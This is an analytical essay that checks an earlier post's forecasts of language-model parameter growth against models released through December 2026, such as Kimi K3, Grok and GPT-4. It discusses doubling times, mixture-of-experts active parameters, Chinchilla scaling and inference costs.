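GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in May 2020. July 2026 was 74 months later, so with a doubling time of $T$ months the projected size for that month is $175 \times 2^{74/T}$ billion.

| Doubling time | What the post applied it to | Projected size, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | all domains, 2000 to 2016–2018 | 1.5 trillion |
| 18 months | all domains, 2000 to 2016–2018 | 3.0 trillion |
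| 8 months | language models after that | 107 trillion |
| 4 months | language models after that | 65,000 trillion |

These figures can be compared with a model released that same month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) dates the release to 16 July. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which is four doublings, or one every 18.5 months.

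The post gave the slower range, which appears to succeed here, for the years before 2016–2018. For the language models of its own time, it gave the faster range, which overestimates Kimi K3's parameter count by a factor of 38 at 8 months per doubling and 23,000 at 4 months.

Kimi K3 was still the largest open model in early December 2026, tied with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* both list K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters. The next largest are M4, at 2.74 trillion (MiniMax, 2026), and Qwen3.8-Max, at 2.4 trillion (Alibaba, 2026). If the end date is moved to December and the size stays at 2.8 trillion, the doubling time since GPT-3 is just under 20 months.

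The closed model Grok 3 may have been larger, and earlier. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes this as twice the base size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts those two at about 3 trillion. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so the doubling time from GPT-3 to Grok 3 would be 14 months. The largest known size then hardly changed for almost two years. Record sizes grow in steps, so a doubling time calculated from two records depends a lot on whether it ends just after a step or just before the next one.

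### The choice of starting point

The starting point matters even more. Here are the doubling times from several well-known language models to Kimi K3.

| Starting model | Date | Parameters | Doubling time to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 months |
| Hypothetical model a tenth the size of GPT-3 | May 2020 | 17.5 billion | 10 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 18.5 months |
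| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 82 months |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 21.5 months |
| GPT-4 (size unconfirmed) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 63 months |

GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier dense language model, so a trend line through typical notable systems would have passed well below it in 2020. The table therefore includes a hypothetical model of 17.5 billion parameters. Starting from that model, doubling every 18 months gives only 0.3 trillion parameters by July 2026, and doubling every 8 months gives about 11 trillion. The real figure, 2.8 trillion, is between the two. The 8-month projection is four times too high from this starting point, compared with 38 times from GPT-3, so the close match between the 18-month projection from GPT-3 and the real figure is partly luck. The 4-month rate gives a figure that is far too high from any of these starting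 points.

Measuring from GPT-2 gives a doubling time of almost exactly 8 months, but this is a poor test of the post because its rates were estimated after the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Switch is in one way a better comparison for Kimi K3 than GPT-3 is, because Switch and Kimi K3 are both mixture-of-experts models. By that comparison, the largest models have barely grown. The biggest system in the original dataset, Facebook's recommender with 12 trillion parameters, is more than four times the size of Kimi K3.

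The models have shrunk if only active parameters are counted. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them at a time. Raschka lists 104 billion active parameters for both K3 and K3.1 Pro, or 3.7% of each model's total. That is about 40% fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. None of the 94 models in Raschka's table uses as many as GPT-3 did, and PaLM, a dense model, used 540 billion.

For typical notable models, the regressions by Villalobos and colleagues end in 2022, but Raschka's table allows a rough check on recent years. The median total size is 230 billion parameters for the 19 models from 2025 and 309 billion for the 74 from 2026. The median therefore grew by about a third in a year, a rate that would double it in a little over two years. Had it doubled every 8 months, it would have reached about 650 billion.

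This is weak evidence about a long-run trend. It covers two years and only open models with inactive parameters, and it counts updated versions of the same model separately. The table also wasn't built to represent notable models, so the median partly reflects how many small models Raschka chose to include.

### GPT-4 and its smaller successors

The fast growth may have lasted until early 2023. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. If it is right, models doubled in size about every 10 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, only a little slower than the 8-month doubling at the slow end of the 2021 post's range. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, noted that at this pace models would have reached nearly 10 trillion parameters by December 2024, though the 10-month doubling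 time gives about 8 trillion.

Erdil argued instead that the leading models had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4. Part of the evidence came from open models, whose sizes are public. The best at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were dense and did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues had called trends in size relevant to forecasting "model size and thus AI capabilities", but here capabilities had improved while size fell.

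For closed models, Erdil inferred size from price and speed. A larger model takes more computation and more memory traffic for every token, so it is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. The comparison for OpenAI's models went like this:

| Model | Output speed, tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
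| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 |

Erdil then used an internal Epoch model to estimate how fast and at what cost Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, assuming each chip cost $3 an hour. Only a model much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. Allowing for OpenAI's likely profit margin, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

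Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million tokens. With a highly optimised setup, a company could perhaps have served GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Since Anthropic presumably charged a good deal more than its costs, Erdil guessed that Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters.

The method's weakness is that price and speed are better clues to how much work a model does per token than to how many parameters it holds. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it has seven times as many parameters as Erdil estimated for Sonnet. MiniMax M4 is almost as large as Kimi K3 and costs $3.10 outside China, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. Better hardware and different profit margins probably explain some of this, but so does the small share of parameters that each model uses per token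 (M4 uses 66 billion). Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size by scaling down GPT-4 without changing its design, so if GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters than GPT-4 did, its total could be well above 200 billion.

Musk's figures for Grok point to a similar but later decline, and they are not inferred from prices. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters each, but the model answering most Grok requests on the social network X in mid-2026 had only 0.5 trillion. Its successor, Grok 4.5, has 1.5 trillion, half as many as Grok 4.

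Erdil ended with two forecasts. The first was an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil had in mind models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. Their developers haven't published their sizes, and GPT-4's size is unconfirmed, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the forecast was right. Grok 3 would count in its favour, but most of the large open models of 2025 would count against it, including DeepSeek's, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with 1 trillion.

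The second forecast gave a 60% chance that the largest sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, a period that ends in about 2028. The forecast looks right so far based on the disclosed figures, but the same secrecy will make it hard to tell whether it was.

### Disclosed sizes in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while training compute continued to rise. It uses Epoch AI's database of notable models as of 12 February 2026. The report adds that the flat trend probably understates the real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models.

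This selection effect is probably large. OpenAI and Google together produced 31 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The only OpenAI models in Raschka's table are two small open ones, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the size of OpenAI's flagship models can't be inferred from them. Up to 2022, the largest known sizes mostly reflected what the leading American companies could build, but by 2026 they mostly reflected what Chinese developers of open models had chosen to release.

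The report also describes a model with 32 billion parameters as nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has between 2.8 and 2.9 trillion. This fits poorly with the report's own headline, since sizes had supposedly levelled off at 1 trillion and at least one notable model of 2025 was well above that.

Disclosed sizes started rising again soon after the February snapshot. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot AI had released the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Alibaba had passed 1 trillion that September. DeepSeek followed in April 2026 with V4, its first model of that size (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). The largest version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as Switch had five years earlier. Kimi K3 came three months later. The largest open model grew by a factor of 2.8 in the year between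 Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, doubling about every 8 months. But this again compares two records, and MiniMax M4, released in December, was no larger than Kimi K3.

The closed models may be larger still. Chang writes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models have an estimated "trillions of parameters", without saying who made the estimate or how. According to 新智元, Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Musk hasn't said which will become Grok 5, and neither had come out by early December. If xAI had released them that month, parameter counts would have doubled every 15 months since GPT-3 based on the smaller model, or every 13.5 months based on the larger. Even the 10-trillion model would have less than a tenth of the parameters projected from an 8-month doubling time.

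### Why growth slowed

Training compute kept growing quickly after 2020, so a lack of compute can't be the main reason. The question is why developers spent so little of it on size. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of (active) parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A developer with more compute can build a larger model, train it on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of the increase should go into size, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow equally fast, so that $N$ grows as $C^{0.5}$. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

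Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year. That is between the rates that Sevilla and colleagues measured up to 2022 for all models (about 4.3-fold) and for language models (about 5.7-fold). Compute then doubles every 5.2 months, and dividing by the exponent gives the doubling time of $N$:

| Scaling law | Growth in $N$ per year | Doubling time of $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
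| Chinchilla | 2.2-fold | 10 months |

The post found that the parameter counts of language models doubled every 4 to 8 months. That range includes the rate Kaplan's law implies, so the growth was close to what developers following the law would have produced.

Moving to Chinchilla scaling also brought a one-time drop in model size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, whereas the usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla paper is about 20. With GPT-3's compute, that rule gives a model less than a third of GPT-3's size, with about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

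But the new law explains only a small part of the slowdown. From 50 billion parameters in May 2020, doubling every 10 months would give about 7 trillion active parameters by July 2026, or 70 times as many as Kimi K3 has. Moonshot AI surely had less compute than the richest American companies, but since $N$ grows with the square root of $C$, its compute would have to be almost 5,000 times below the trend to explain the whole gap.

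The cost of running models probably matters more. Erdil argues that until March 2023 developers mainly tried to reach a given level of performance with as little training compute as possible. Then demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that processes $S$ tokens for its users costs

$$6ND + 2NS$$

operations over its lifetime. Once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it saw in training, running it has cost as much as training it. Every parameter adds to both terms, while extra training text adds only to the first. A developer expecting many users therefore does better with a smaller model trained for longer than the Chinchilla law suggests. Meta did this with Llama: Llama 3 took far more training compute than Llama 2, but its 70-billion-parameter version was no larger.

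Developers could also improve small models through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The simplest way is to train the small model on text written by the large one. Erdil thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from larger models. If so, the models people used were smaller than the largest ones the companies had trained.

Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small. Before them, a model was fast enough if it wrote about as quickly as people read. A model that generates ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token of its answer has to run much faster to answer in the same time. Erdil also points to synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models. Developers can use more compute without building a larger model by using a lot of it to produce each token, much as AlphaGo's developers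 did with self-play.

Erdil doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed, and no public data would allow it. The growing use of mixture-of-experts models further complicates any estimate, because it let total parameters rise again without increasing the computation per token. In the disclosed models, the parameters that fell were the active ones, which costs per token limit the most.

### Reasons to expect larger models again

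Several of these causes can't keep shrinking models indefinitely. The switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's was a one-time change. Erdil also doubted that demand would soon jump again as suddenly as it had after GPT-4, and thought there were limits to what very small models could do, however good their training data.

Erdil also argued that as chips improve, the same budget buys more computation for each answer, and larger models probably make better use of it. A small model may do better when it can generate only a little text, but over a long chain of reasoning it may lose track of its reasoning or miss patterns that a harder problem requires. So cheaper computation should raise the best size for a model even when it reasons at length. The total parameter counts of the open models of 2026 fit this expectation. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, about three times Kimi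 K2's 32 billion but still fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

Erdil expected cost to limit model size, though. Hardware from 2024 could have run a model with 100 trillion parameters, about the size models would reach by July 2026 if they had doubled every 8 months since GPT-3. Erdil estimated that such a model would generate 10 to 20 tokens per second at $3,000 per million tokens, which is 200 times the price of Kimi K3 and nearly as much as hiring a person for the same task. Erdil guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would beat it by reasoning for longer, but warned against putting much weight on that guess.
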